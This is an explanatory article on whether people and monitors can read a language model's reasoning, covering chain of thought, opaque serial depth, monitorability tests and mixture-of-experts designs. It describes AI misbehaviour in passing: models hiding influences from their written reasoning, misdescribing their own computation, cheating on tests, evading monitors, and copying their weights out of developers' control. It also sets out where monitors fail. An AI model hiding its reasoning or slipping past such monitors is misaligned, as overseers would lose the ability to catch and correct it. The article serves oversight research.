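# How AI architecture decides whether people can read a model's intermediate reasoning

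## Where a language model's reasoning can be read

A large language model is a program that continues text, one short piece at a time. In 2021 and 2022, researchers found that these models do much better on hard questions if they first write out their working. This working, which a model writes for itself, is called the chain of thought (CoT). Most of it is in ordinary language, so people can read it. Automated systems called monitors, which are often language models themselves, can also read it to search for signs of misbehaviour.

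The rest of the computation takes place in latent states, lists of numbers inside the network that nobody can read directly. The model's architecture, the way the parts of the network connect, heavily influences how much of the reasoning ends up in the text. Nearly all leading models are transformers, a design from 2017. An ordinary transformer cannot reason for long without writing, but some other designs can. Researchers call reasoning in a form that people cannot reliably understand "neuralese". Hashim (2026) explains it for a general audience in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*

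### Tokens, layers and the cache

Before text reaches the network, software splits it into tokens, which can be common words, fragments of rarer words, groups of digits or punctuation marks. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers whose length is the model's width. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its result to the vector instead of replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream.

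Every layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. For each token, the layer computes a key, which works like a label, and a value, which holds the content behind the label. It also computes a query for the current token, compares the query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, and adds up their values, giving the most weight to the best matches. The feed-forward network works on one token's vector at a time. Because attention uses only the current and earlier tokens, a new token cannot change the vectors of the old ones.

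Since the old keys and values never change, the software can keep them in memory, in the key-value cache, and reuse them for each new token. The reference model, a made-up transformer used here as an example, has 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and room for 131,072 tokens of text. Its cache grows by 60 × 2 × 8,192 numbers, or 983,040, with every token. (Many real models share keys and values within a layer and store fewer.) A transformer therefore carries a great deal of unreadable material forward from token to token, though the architecture limits where in the stack that material can go.

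After the top layer, the model converts the last token's vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, which may hold perhaps 100,000 tokens. The software turns these scores into probabilities, then uses them to draw the next token at random, a step called sampling. One run of the network from input to output is called a forward pass. In an ordinary model, each pass produces one token, which joins the input for the next pass.

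The logit lens shows which words are nearest to a latent state. It takes the vector from a middle layer and applies the conversion that the model itself applies only after the top layer. The resulting words often make sense in the upper layers, but in some models the lower layers give nothing readable.

### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

Suppose a toy transformer with four layers is given the problem (17 × 6 + 48) ÷ 5, where each arithmetic operation uses two layers and every number is a single token. Real networks are much less tidy, but their number of layers also limits how many operations they can do in sequence before producing a token.

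In the first forward pass, layers 1 and 2 multiply 17 by 6 and leave 102 in the vector. Layers 3 and 4 add 48 and leave 150. The division would need two more layers, but the model has only four, so it must now produce a token.

Suppose the model writes a dot. The next pass begins at layer 1 with the vector for a dot. Through attention, each layer can use earlier work, but only what the earlier tokens held on entering that same layer. The product 102 was ready by layer 3, so layer 3 can fetch it from the cache, and layers 3 and 4 can add 48 again. The result is 150 at the top of the stack, with no layers left. The 150 never enters the cache, because there is no fifth layer to compute a key and a value from it, so even a thousand dots would give the same result.

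Now suppose the model writes "150". It takes this token as input and can use all its layers again to continue from the intermediate result. Layers 1 and 2 retrieve the 5 from the question and divide 150 by it, giving 30 with two layers left.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) describes these movements as directions on a diagram with the layers stacked vertically and the tokens running from left to right. Inside a transformer, information can go up or right, and only a written token brings it back down. Such a token is an interpretable bottleneck, meaning that later computation must pass through it and people can read its content. Opaque serial depth measures how long a computation can run between two such bottlenecks. The bottleneck is also narrow. One choice among 100,000 tokens carries at most about 17 bits,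 whereas the vector the reference model uses to make that choice has 8,192 numbers.

The limit applies to steps that depend on one another. Within a single pass, a transformer does a great deal of work in parallel, and its stacked layers also allow some sequential steps. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes what happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it named the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Researchers found an internal representation of Texas, followed by one of Austin. When they replaced the Texas representation with one of California, the answer changed to Sacramento. This is latent reasoning on a small scale, since the model carried out dependent steps in its latent states without writing any text between them.

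### Necessity and propensity

In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations based a safety argument on this feature of the transformer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gave two reasons to expect that monitors can learn something from what models write.

"Chain of Thought Monitorability" (Korbak et al., 2025) gives necessity as one reason a model's reasoning can be read. The most severe harms, such as a model copying itself out of its developer's control unnoticed, seem to require planning, and planning requires working memory to store intermediate results and build on them. When a transformer works through a long enough series of dependent steps, it has to use its chain of thought as that memory. So a model that plans something elaborate must write down at least part of the plan.

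That much follows from the architecture, but the architecture does not ensure that anyone can understand the writing. The toy model could have written "cat" for 150 and still reached the right sum, as long as later passes treated "cat" as 150. Korbak and colleagues rely on training to explain why the writing is readable, since models first learn from an immense amount of human text and tend to keep using words as people do. This is an observation about current models, and further training could undo it. Training that rewards only correct final answers puts no particular pressure on a model to keep its notes in good English.

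Researchers can measure how hard a task must be before a model needs to write out its reasoning. They forbid the chain of thought and test what the model can still do, which is called its no-CoT capability. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (June 2026), Ward, Gould and Woodruff reported that GPT-5.5, when made to answer at once, correctly answered about half of the questions that take a person roughly three minutes. That may be enough to decide whether a scenario looks like a test, but they judge that it is probably too little to work out a long-term plan to gain power. They treat the figure as a lower bound because better prompting might raise it.

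The other reason is propensity, meaning that models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. Misbehaving models have written remarks as plain as "Let's hack". Monitors can use such remarks, but nothing in the network forces a model to make them. Training that penalises long answers could remove the habit, and so could anything a model learns about being monitored. Korbak and colleagues admitted that they could not tell how many of monitoring's known successes came from necessity and how many from propensity. This matters because on an easy task the model may have done the objectionable part in its latent states, so a clean chain of thought is weak evidence of good behaviour.

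### Present, understandable, and true to the computation

People who call a model's reasoning "readable" may mean that it appears as text, that people can understand the text, or that the text reflects what drove the answer. Reasoning can have some of these properties without having all three.

A model can write text that contains no reasoning. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, stopped 13 leading models from writing any working and put meaningless filler before the answer instead, such as a list of animal names that was the same for every question. On simple synthetic tasks, accuracy rose by up to 13 percentage points. The dots in the toy example suggest one explanation, which is that filler adds columns where a network can do more work in parallel, although it adds no layers. Baherwani and colleagues caution that some of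 the gain may come from the way extra tokens shift positions and attention.

It is easier to check whether text is understandable. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) used a language model to grade chains of thought for legibility (whether a person can follow them) and coverage (whether they contain every step a person would need to reach the answer). Five reasoning models from 2025 scored between 97% and 100% on legibility and between 95% and 99% on coverage. The test included only hard questions that the models had answered correctly, and none of the models was trying to hide anything, so these scores describe default behaviour under good conditions.

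A clear and complete derivation may still differ from the computation that produced the answer. Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One path through the network estimates the sum while a parallel path works out the last digit, and the two combine to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the standard method of carrying the 1. When given the cosine of a large number to work out, it sometimes claimed to have run a calculation, but the researchers could find no trace of that calculation inside the network.

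Researchers call this last property faithfulness. Nobody can observe it directly in a large model, which is one reason many of them now prefer to study monitorability, which is how well an observer can tell properties of a model's behaviour from its reasoning, its actions or both. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) measures faithfulness by whether the chain of thought helps to predict the model's answer to a slightly altered question. It measures monitorability by whether a monitor that reads only the chain of thought can detect an influence that changed the answer. An unfaithful chain of thought can therefore pass the monitorability test if it reveals that influence.

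### Can a model leave out what mattered?

The main objection to relying on written reasoning is that it can omit what drove the answer. Defenders of monitoring argued that in the early examples of this, the questions were easy enough for the model to answer without writing, so the text was an afterthought.

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, closed off that explanation. In one of their tasks a small open model, Qwen3-8B, chose among ten thyroid diagnoses on the basis of a patient's record. They kept only cases in which the model, made to answer at once, gave the right diagnosis with a probability below 1%. Then they deleted one item from the record, such as the patient's sex, sampled the model's reasoning many times with and without it, and compared how often the diagnosis was right. If p₁ is the success rate with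 the item and p₀ the rate without it, then at least

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

of the correct answers owed something to the item. With rates of 50% and 40%, for example, the share would be 20%. A chain of thought that reports what mattered should use the item in its reasoning at least that often.

Sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and an entry named "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%, yet the written reasoning almost never used either. The tasks were harmless and the largest model had 31 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to leading models. But it does show that a model can need its chain of thought and still leave out something that influenced its answer.

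The usual reply is that reasoning is hard to leave out when the task requires it. The evidence comes from *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (August 2025) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The paper treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad for work too long for one forward pass. METR gave three models mathematics questions that they had failed ten times out of ten, along with a clue to the answer, so a correct answer meant that the model had used the clue. Some of the 131 clues stated the answer, while others had to be worked out, such as a fake software update that gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002.

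When a model could not decode the clue without writing out the steps, METR found only three runs out of 21,272 in which it plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue. The models often failed a stricter test, which counted only whether the text admitted to using a clue, even when the clues were complicated. But a monitor that saw the question, reasoning and answer, but not the clue, still caught 99.3% of the cases of clue use and correctly cleared 96.2% of the runs without a clue. However, METR had to use a rather unnatural prompt to get the models to use the clues reliably, and this may have made them mention the clues more often.

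These findings are compatible because the clue and the patient's sex require different work from the model. Decoding a difficult clue takes several steps that serve no other purpose, and the model has to carry them out somewhere. Using the patient's sex takes no separate steps. Bürger and colleagues tested whether it affected the answer only at the end, after the model had written the reasoning it needed. They took reasoning that the model had produced without the item, stopped it at the point where the answer had settled, restored the item to the record while holding the earlier internal states fixed, and read off the new answer. This reproduced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence must therefore have come through the written reasoning, perhaps through slight changes to many steps, with no single step that a monitor could identify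 as the cause.

Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to become reliable once the behaviour being monitored takes up enough consecutive forward passes of its own, as long as training has not taught the model to disguise its reasoning. They have not yet tested this, and nobody has established which kinds of dangerous behaviour would meet the condition. A scheme to copy a model's weights to an outside server probably would, but a slight bias in which job applicants a model recommends probably would not. Korbak and colleagues leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning.

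## Measuring how much reasoning can stay unwritten

The argument from necessity applies to reasoning that is too long to fit between one written token and the next. To apply it to a particular model, researchers need to know how much reasoning fits. They have tried to calculate this from the model's design, which they can do before training. They have also tested how much a monitor can learn from the text that trained models write.

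### The network as a circuit

The word "layer" has no exact meaning, so counting layers is an imprecise way to do the calculation, even though it seems the natural one. A transformer layer contains attention, a feed-forward network and several small rescaling steps, but the designer of a new architecture might group the same arithmetic differently. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead used complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much computation a problem needs.

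They treat the network as a circuit, a diagram of simple operations called gates, connected by wires that each carry one number. A gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to a single number. The depth of the circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output. Gates that do not depend on each other can run at the same time, so depth is the time the computation would take with unlimited processors.

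Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but only three sequential steps, because four additions can happen at once, then two, then the last. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up. This rule accounts for most of a network's depth, since a network mostly multiplies numbers by learned weights and adds up the products.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through an example network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds the products, and replaces a negative result with zero.

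- In the first hidden layer each unit receives only one number, so there is nothing to add up. The multiplication and the final function give a depth of 2.
- In the second hidden layer each unit receives four numbers. The multiplications take one step, the sum takes two and the function takes one, which makes 4.
- The output needs one step of multiplication and two of addition, which makes 3.

The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. If the hidden layers were 256 times as wide, with 1,024 units each, every sum would take ten steps instead of two and the depth would be 25, less than three times as much.

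To apply this to a language model, Brown-Cohen and colleagues combine all its forward passes into one large circuit. The circuit contains a copy of the network for each pass, and each copy receives the tokens that earlier copies produced. They mark the points, or nodes, whose content people can read. In an ordinary transformer, these are the tokens of the prompt and the tokens the model writes. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path from one marked node to another with no marked node in between. Writing more tokens does not raise this number, because the count restarts at each token.

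Many different circuits can compute the same function, and the definition uses the shallowest:

depth = the minimum, over all allowed circuits, of the longest path in the circuit

"Allowed" sets a limit on the circuit's size. Without one, an enormous table listing the right output for every possible input could replace any computation, so every computation would count as shallow. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the number of gates to be at most polynomial in the number of the network's weights. Finding the shallowest allowed circuit is infeasible in practice, but the depth of any allowed circuit that computes the function is an upper bound on the minimum, and the network as designed is already such a circuit.

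A result in complexity theory supports the claim that elaborate planning must pass through the chain of thought. If conjectures that most complexity theorists accept are true, some problems that a computer can solve in reasonable time cannot be solved by any shallow circuit of reasonable size. Planning a series of actions whose results are uncertain is one of these problems. But the result is about how depth must grow as problems grow, so it does not establish which plans would fit inside any one network.

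### Depth in ordinary transformers

Take a transformer with L layers, vectors of D numbers and a text of T tokens. Each layer contains several sums over the width of the vector, which take about log D steps each, and attention adds up values from as many as T tokens, which takes about log T. The opaque serial depth is therefore

O(L(log T + log D))

where O(…) means that the depth grows no faster than this expression, apart from a constant factor. Doubling the layers doubles the bound, while doubling the text or the width adds only a few steps per layer.

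Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out upper bounds by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models, each at its maximum text length. They also wrote a program that reads a model's code and calculates a bound.

| Model | Layers | Bound by hand | Bound by program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 14,856 |

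In the smallest model, 22 of the 26 layers can attend to only the last 512 tokens, and each has a depth of 169. The other four can attend to the whole text of about 32,000 tokens, and each has a depth of 181. Turning tokens into vectors and the final vectors into scores adds 48, so the total depth is 22 × 169 + 4 × 181 + 48 = 4,490. Doubling the length of the text would add only 8 to this total. The largest model has roughly 27 times as many weights as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth.

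The program takes seconds, while the work can take hours by hand, but its bounds are about 28% higher than those worked out by hand. It follows the code step by step and misses shortcuts. For instance, when the code adds a constant to a finished sum, the program counts an extra step, although the constant could have been included in the sum as one more item.

### Redwood Research's version

All of these figures depend on which nodes count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that choice to the user, but suggest judging a node by whether people can use its content to answer questions about the model's reasoning, and by what training optimised that content for. Tokens that a model learned to use by imitating human text are good candidates, but less so after heavy training towards some other goal.

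Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, turned the evidence from training into fixed rules in September 2026. The fuller account came later from Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. They call their measure NLS depth, where NLS stands for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated. A node counts as readable if it meets these conditions:

- The model first learned to produce this output by imitating material that people understand. Text qualifies, and so do code, images and audio.
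- The output contains only tokens that got their meaning in this way, apart from a few with a plain function, such as marking the end of a text. This excludes vectors, newly invented tokens and blends of several tokens.
- Nobody has altered the model so that it treats the tokens as some other kind of data. Otherwise a developer could translate latent states into English-looking words after each pass and back again before the next, and the words would be only a wrapper.
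- Training does not send error signals back through the tokens. Developers train networks by backpropagation, which traces an error backwards and works out how each number along the way should change. In an ordinary model this stops at the token, because sampling is a choice between separate options and has no small adjustments to make.

Sheffield and colleagues think the other conditions already imply the last one. They state it anyway because backpropagation through a token seems especially likely to give the token a meaning no person could recognise.

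They also allow more powerful gates. A gate may compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, and a circuit may have up to 10²⁶ gates. Multiplying two numbers by fixed weights and adding the results then takes one step instead of two. Gemma's latent states consist of 16-bit numbers, so two fit on one wire, which shortens many sums by another step. Under these rules, the bound for Gemma 3 1B falls to 1,954.

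For a standard transformer with L layers, width d and a text of S tokens, they give the approximation

NLS depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. Most of it comes from six sums in every layer. In the reference model, with its 60 layers, they are as follows.

| Operation in one layer | Numbers to add up | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Computing queries, keys and values | 8,192 | 13 |
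| Comparing a query with a key | 128 | 7 |
| Adding up the values of all tokens so far | 131,072 | 17 |
| Combining the results of attention | 8,192 | 13 |
| Entering the feed-forward network | 8,192 | 13 |
| Leaving the feed-forward network | 32,768 | 15 |
| Remaining small operations | | 8 |
| Total | | 86 |

The comparison involves only 128 numbers because attention divides the vector into parts, called heads, that work separately. The feed-forward network has an inner width of 32,768, which is four times the width of the vector, a common choice. The formula gives the same total, since 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86. With 60 layers, the NLS depth is 60 × 86 = 5,160.

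For Gemma 3 1B, the formula gives 26 × 76 = 1,976, about 1% above the detailed count, even though it assumes that every layer attends to the whole text.

Doubling the text length would raise the reference model's depth by 60, and doubling the width would raise it by 240. A 10,000-token chain of thought would not raise it at all. But if the model passed itself 10,000 unreadable vectors instead, the depth would be 10,000 × 5,160, or 51.6 million. Sheffield and colleagues designed the measure mainly to detect changes this large.

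Ordinary growth is much slower. Sheffield and colleagues found that depth in open models has risen roughly with the fourth root of the number of weights a model uses for each token. They also use a standard rule of thumb that this number grows with the square root of the computing power spent on training, which means depth grows with the eighth root of computing power. If computing power keeps rising fivefold each year, depth rises by a factor of 5^(1/8), or about 1.22, each year and doubles every three to four years. No open model that writes out its reasoning has an NLS depth above 17,000. Developers have instead added sequential steps by training models to write more. Leading companies do not publish their designs, so the trend may not hold for them, though Sheffield and colleagues would be surprised to find a closed model with an NLS depth above 34,000.

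### Testing what a monitor can learn

Depth describes what a network could do without writing, but researchers have to test a trained model's behaviour to find out what it actually puts into its text. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) presented 13 tests in 24 settings. A longer paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, describes them in full. There are three kinds of test.

An intervention test changes the input, for example by adding a hint, and compares the model's behaviour with and without the change. The monitor must then find evidence of what caused the difference in the model's reasoning. Some models would have given the hinted answer without the hint, so the scoring corrects for this using (p₁ − p₀) / p₁, the same ratio that Bürger and colleagues applied to their thyroid patients.

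A process test uses a problem that can be solved in only a few ways, such as a mathematics problem that requires one of a handful of theorems. Experts list these routes beforehand, and the monitor has to identify which one the model took.

An outcome-property test depends on a fact about the result that researchers can check for themselves. For example, if a model's program passes the automatic checks for an impossible programming task, the model must have cheated, and a good monitor should find signs of cheating in the reasoning.

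OpenAI scores the monitor with a number called g-mean²:

g-mean² = share of positive cases caught × share of negative cases cleared

A monitor that catches 90% of the cheating and clears 80% of the honest runs scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. One that flags every run scores 0 because it clears none of the honest runs, and one that decides by coin toss scores 0.25.

Many studies use a different score, F1, which combines the share of bad cases caught with the share of alarms that are correct. *CoT monitorability* (2026), a researcher's blog post, explains that g-mean² separates the quality of monitoring from how often the model misbehaves. A monitor that correctly classifies 90% of bad runs and 90% of good ones has an F1 of 0.9 if half of all runs are bad, but only about 0.15 if 1% are bad. Its g-mean² is 0.81 in both cases. This makes g-mean² better for comparing models, but it doesn't show how many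 alarms are false, which matters to anyone who has to deal with them. When 1% of runs are bad, eleven out of every twelve of this monitor's alarms are false.

OpenAI found that the chain of thought gave a monitor far more information than the model's actions and answers alone in almost every setting. Models that reasoned at greater length were generally easier to monitor. Scores were very low on Scruples, a set of tasks that tests whether a monitor can detect from the reasoning that a model is trying to please the user. Leaning towards a user's opinion may need no separate steps, much like using a patient's sex in the thyroid task.

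OpenAI also tracked monitorability during two large runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for succeeding at tasks. Monitorability rose at first and then changed little. This finding covers only models from 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra-class models could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly when OpenAI had told them to.

In another experiment, OpenAI trained a family of models across a hundredfold range of pretraining compute and compared them at equal capability. A small model that wrote a lot could match a larger one that wrote little, and it was easier to monitor. We would expect this if larger networks do more of their reasoning between tokens. OpenAI calls the extra compute needed to use the small model the monitorability tax. The larger models were both deeper and wider, so the experiment can't separate the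 effects of depth and width. OpenAI also trained each model only once.

Monitoring also improved when OpenAI asked a model follow-up questions after it had answered, such as whether it had done anything "sketchy". Most of the gain came from the reasoning the model wrote before replying to these questions, and less came from the replies themselves. Follow-up questions can therefore reveal at least some of what the first chain of thought left out.

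Chance can distort these scores. In one test, which gives a model a reason to answer wrongly on purpose, monitorability appeared to fall late in a training run. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced this fall to chance in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. They run each problem 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without it. When the intervention has no real effect, random variation makes it look effective on about half of the problems, and the monitor is marked down for missing an influence that never existed. Their correction uses 60% of the runs to decide whether the effect is real and the other 40% to calculate the score. After this correction, the later part of the training run had too few valid problems to report a score.

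The tests can therefore stop working when a model no longer responds to the temptation. When Engels, McDougall and colleagues ran OpenAI's tests on two Google models for *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), they had to drop five sets of intervention problems because at least one model hardly reacted to the change, and another set because one model never misbehaved.

### Weaknesses of the depth measure

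The main practical advantage of NLS depth is that developers can calculate it before training, when they can still choose a different design. The calculation requires only the design, the training plan and how they intend to run the model. A monitorability test comes after they have paid for training, and its result depends on which tasks the researchers picked.

The tradeoff is that NLS depth cannot depend on what the text turns out to look like. If reinforcement learning gradually turned the reference model's notes into gibberish, its NLS depth would still be 5,160, because the tokens began as natural language and nobody deliberately gave them another use. Sheffield and colleagues considered requiring the text to stay legible, but feared that developers would then train the reasoning to look like clean English, which could make it less honest.

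Brown-Cohen and colleagues also suggest a paraphrase check for doubtful cases. Another system rewords the model's reasoning while keeping the meaning a person would see in it, and researchers test whether the model does as well with the new wording. If the model relied on a hidden code, the rewording should destroy the code and performance should drop. Performance may also drop just because the wording is unfamiliar, so some light training beforehand helps. Like the legibility requirement, this check works only on a finished model. Anyone relying on a low NLS depth therefore also needs evidence about the text itself.

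Another weakness is that all the published figures are upper bounds. For Gemma 3 1B, the bound is 5,728 by the program, 4,490 by hand and 1,954 under Redwood's rules. The last drop comes partly from more powerful gates and partly from a cleverer circuit. No unwritten computation in the model can be longer than the bound, so a low figure is reassuring, but a high one may only mean that nobody has looked hard for a shallower circuit. Figures for different models are comparable only if they come from the same method, applied with the same effort. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that a company with a secret design could state its model's depth as a multiple of a public model's.

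Some long paths also do nothing of interest. The open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 61 layers, each of which twice runs a procedure that repeatedly rescales a small table of numbers. Each run adds 100 to the depth, so the procedure contributes 61 × 2 × 100 = 12,200, most of the model's total. But it handles only 16 numbers at a time and uses no learned weights, so no planning could take place in it. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition. Gates that accept 256-bit inputs could perform the whole procedure in one step, but other parts of the definition would also have to change.

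Without the rescaling, the longest path is only 25% shorter, presumably because the layer's main computation runs in parallel with the rescaling. NLS depth therefore overstates the relevant depth of DeepSeek-V4-Pro by about a third. That error could mislead someone comparing two ordinary transformers, but it would hardly matter next to the 10,000-fold increase in the example of the unreadable vectors.

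The judgement about what is readable can change the result far more. Google's DiffusionGemma drafts a block of text and revises it many times, passing both tokens and vectors from one revision to the next. Engels and colleagues ran the depth program on it and got 608,016 if nobody can read the vectors and 23,571 if people can. For the ordinary Gemma 4 model, which has the same underlying network, the result is 21,235. Engels and colleagues argue that the vectors are largely readable. Under Redwood's conditions the vectors do not count as readable, because they fall outside the vocabulary the model learned from human material. The two groups' results therefore differ by a factor of about 26, although they agree about the network's arithmetic.

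Even an exact figure would describe only how much depth is available, not how much a model uses. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* examined models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and OLMo 2 families and found that layers in the second half contribute much less than those in the first half. Such models may leave some of their depth unused, and different training might lead them to use it.

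There is also no way to convert steps in a circuit into steps of reasoning. A single layer of the reference model takes up 86 of its 5,160 steps, and most of those 86 are spent adding up long lists of numbers. Researchers cannot tell from the total whether a model could work out, in one forward pass, how to copy its weights to an outside server. No-CoT tests like those of Gould, Ward and colleagues come closer to measuring this, but researchers can run them only on a trained model.

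## Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model is a transformer in which each token uses only part of the network. Most large open models now have this design. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists leading open models from a public ranking in June 2026, and the only ones that are not MoE models are Google's own. The design matters for monitoring if it changes how much reasoning a model can do between tokens, or if the choice of experts gives people something new to read.

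### How a router picks experts

In an ordinary (dense) transformer, every token in a layer passes through the same feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer replaces that network with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. The attention layers are the same in both.

1. The router multiplies the token's vector by a table of learned weights, which gives one score for each expert.
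2. It converts the scores into probabilities.
3. It keeps the few experts with the highest probabilities, often eight, and ignores the rest.
4. Each chosen expert computes an output from the same vector.
5. The layer multiplies each output by that expert's probability and adds up the results. Many models first rescale the chosen probabilities so that they sum to 1.

For a token with vector x, the output of the layer is

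y = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x)

where the sum runs over the chosen experts, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ is its weight. Suppose there are four experts with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and the router keeps two. After rescaling, the weights are 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625 and 0.3 ÷ 0.8 = 0.375.

The MoE model in the Gemma 4 family, called 26B-A4B, has 26 billion weights but uses only 3.8 billion of them for any one token. *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) reports that each of the model's 30 layers has 128 experts, of which the router picks eight, and another expert that runs for every token. Nobody assigns subjects to the experts. The router and the experts learn together, usually with a penalty that stops the router from sending nearly all tokens to a few experts.

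### More width, but hardly any more steps

The chosen experts all start from the same vector and can run in parallel, so they add width to the network but leave its length almost unchanged. The reference model's feed-forward network, for example, has an inner width of 32,768, and adding up that many numbers takes 15 steps. Splitting that network into eight experts with an inner width of 4,096 each leaves the total at 15, with 12 steps for the sum inside each expert and 3 to combine the eight outputs.

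If every layer instead has 128 of these experts and the router chooses eight, the model has 16 times as many feed-forward weights, but its longest path is almost the same length. A circuit can run all 128 experts in parallel and discard 120 of the results. The router can do most of its scoring while the experts run, so it adds only a few steps to the 86 in each layer. The NLS depth therefore stays close to 5,160.

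Routing also adds no path from later layers back to earlier ones, so a result from the top layer still has to become a written token before layer 1 can use it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore give MoE and dense transformers the same general bound.

### Where the figure of 4,096 comes from

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that MoE models probably have less opaque serial depth than dense ones. Their program for calculating this depth gave 4,096 for a plain MoE design with 91 billion weights, 11 billion of them active for each token. It gave 11,268 for the dense Gemma 3 12B, which uses a similar number of weights per token.

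But the two models differ in more than routing. The MoE model has 28 layers and a width of 2,048, while Gemma has 48 layers and a width of 3,840. The program also assumed a text of 512 tokens for the MoE model, but used Gemma's maximum of about 128,000.

The formulas that Brown-Cohen and colleagues used for their calculations by hand make it possible to estimate what each difference contributes. For one layer of a Gemma 3 model, the depth is

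45 + 7 log D + 2 log H + log F + 2 log T

where D is the width, H the size of an attention head, F the inner width of the feed-forward network and T the number of tokens that attention covers. Each logarithm is to base 2 and rounded up. The table below is new arithmetic with this formula, not a published result. It starts from Gemma 3 12B and makes the changes one after another. The third column multiplies the bound by hand by 1.287, the ratio between the program's figure and the one by hand for Gemma 3 12B.

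| Change | Bound by hand | Scaled to the program | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Gemma 3 12B) | 8,754 | 11,268 | |
| 28 layers instead of 48 | 5,127 | 6,600 | 65% |
| Text of 512 tokens | 5,006 | 6,444 | 2% |
| Width of 2,048, with smaller heads and inner width | 4,724 | 6,081 | 5% |
| No extra rescaling | 3,408 | 4,387 | 24% |
| Remainder (the MoE model) | | 4,096 | 4% |

The row for width is based on the assumption that each expert has an inner width of 8,192, which fits the total of 91 billion weights. The row for rescaling is based on the assumption that the MoE model lacks some steps that Gemma 3 performs in every layer, which is likely because Brown-Cohen and colleagues call their design "vanilla". The shares also depend on the order of the changes. Removing the extra rescaling first would raise its share to 43% and leave 47% for the number of layers.

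In both orders, the number of layers accounts for the largest share of the gap. The scaling factor is not accurate enough to attribute the remaining 4% to routing, and routing should add a few steps to each layer anyway. The comparison therefore gives no evidence that routing itself makes a model shallower.

The conclusion may still hold for many companies' models, because experts let a developer add weights without adding layers. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) lists 30 layers for Gemma 4 26B-A4B and 60 for the dense Gemma 4 31B. The MoE model has a width of 2,816, and the dense model has a width of 5,376 according to *Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once* (2026). For a text of 131,072 tokens, Redwood Research's approximation gives an NLS depth of about 30 × 82 = 2,460 for the MoE model and 60 × 86 = 5,160 for the dense one. Nearly all of the difference comes from the number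 of layers, and developers can choose to give an MoE model more of them, as with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 61.

### Can a bigger model skip steps?

Depth limits how many steps fit between two tokens, but a model that has stored more results may need fewer steps. The four-layer toy model had to write "150" because working out 17 × 6 + 48 used up all its layers. If one of its experts had stored that result, two layers could have looked it up and the other two could have divided it by 5. An MoE model can store far more such results than a dense model that does the same amount of computation per token.

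The Gemma 4 family offers some evidence. Its MoE model, 26B-A4B, has about as many active weights as the dense E4B but fewer layers, 30 against 42. Google DeepMind tested both without their thinking mode on GraphWalks, in which a model has to follow connections through a network described in a long prompt. The shallower MoE model did considerably better, scoring 72.6 against E4B's 50.9.

The MoE model's lead on GraphWalks is weaker evidence than it appears. The result does not measure no-CoT capability, because a model with its thinking mode switched off can still write steps in its answer. The MoE model was also better at finding passages in texts of 128,000 tokens, scoring 66.3 to 58.5, so part of its lead may come from handling long texts well. A cleaner test would require training models with the same layers and active weights but different numbers of experts, and making them answer immediately.

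The concern fits OpenAI's finding that, at equal capability, a larger model that writes little is harder to monitor than a smaller one that writes a lot. It also makes a low depth less reassuring for a model with a trillion weights than for one with a billion. A shortcut of this kind would increase the measured depth only if it lengthened the longest path, and a memorised answer does not.

### What experts specialise in

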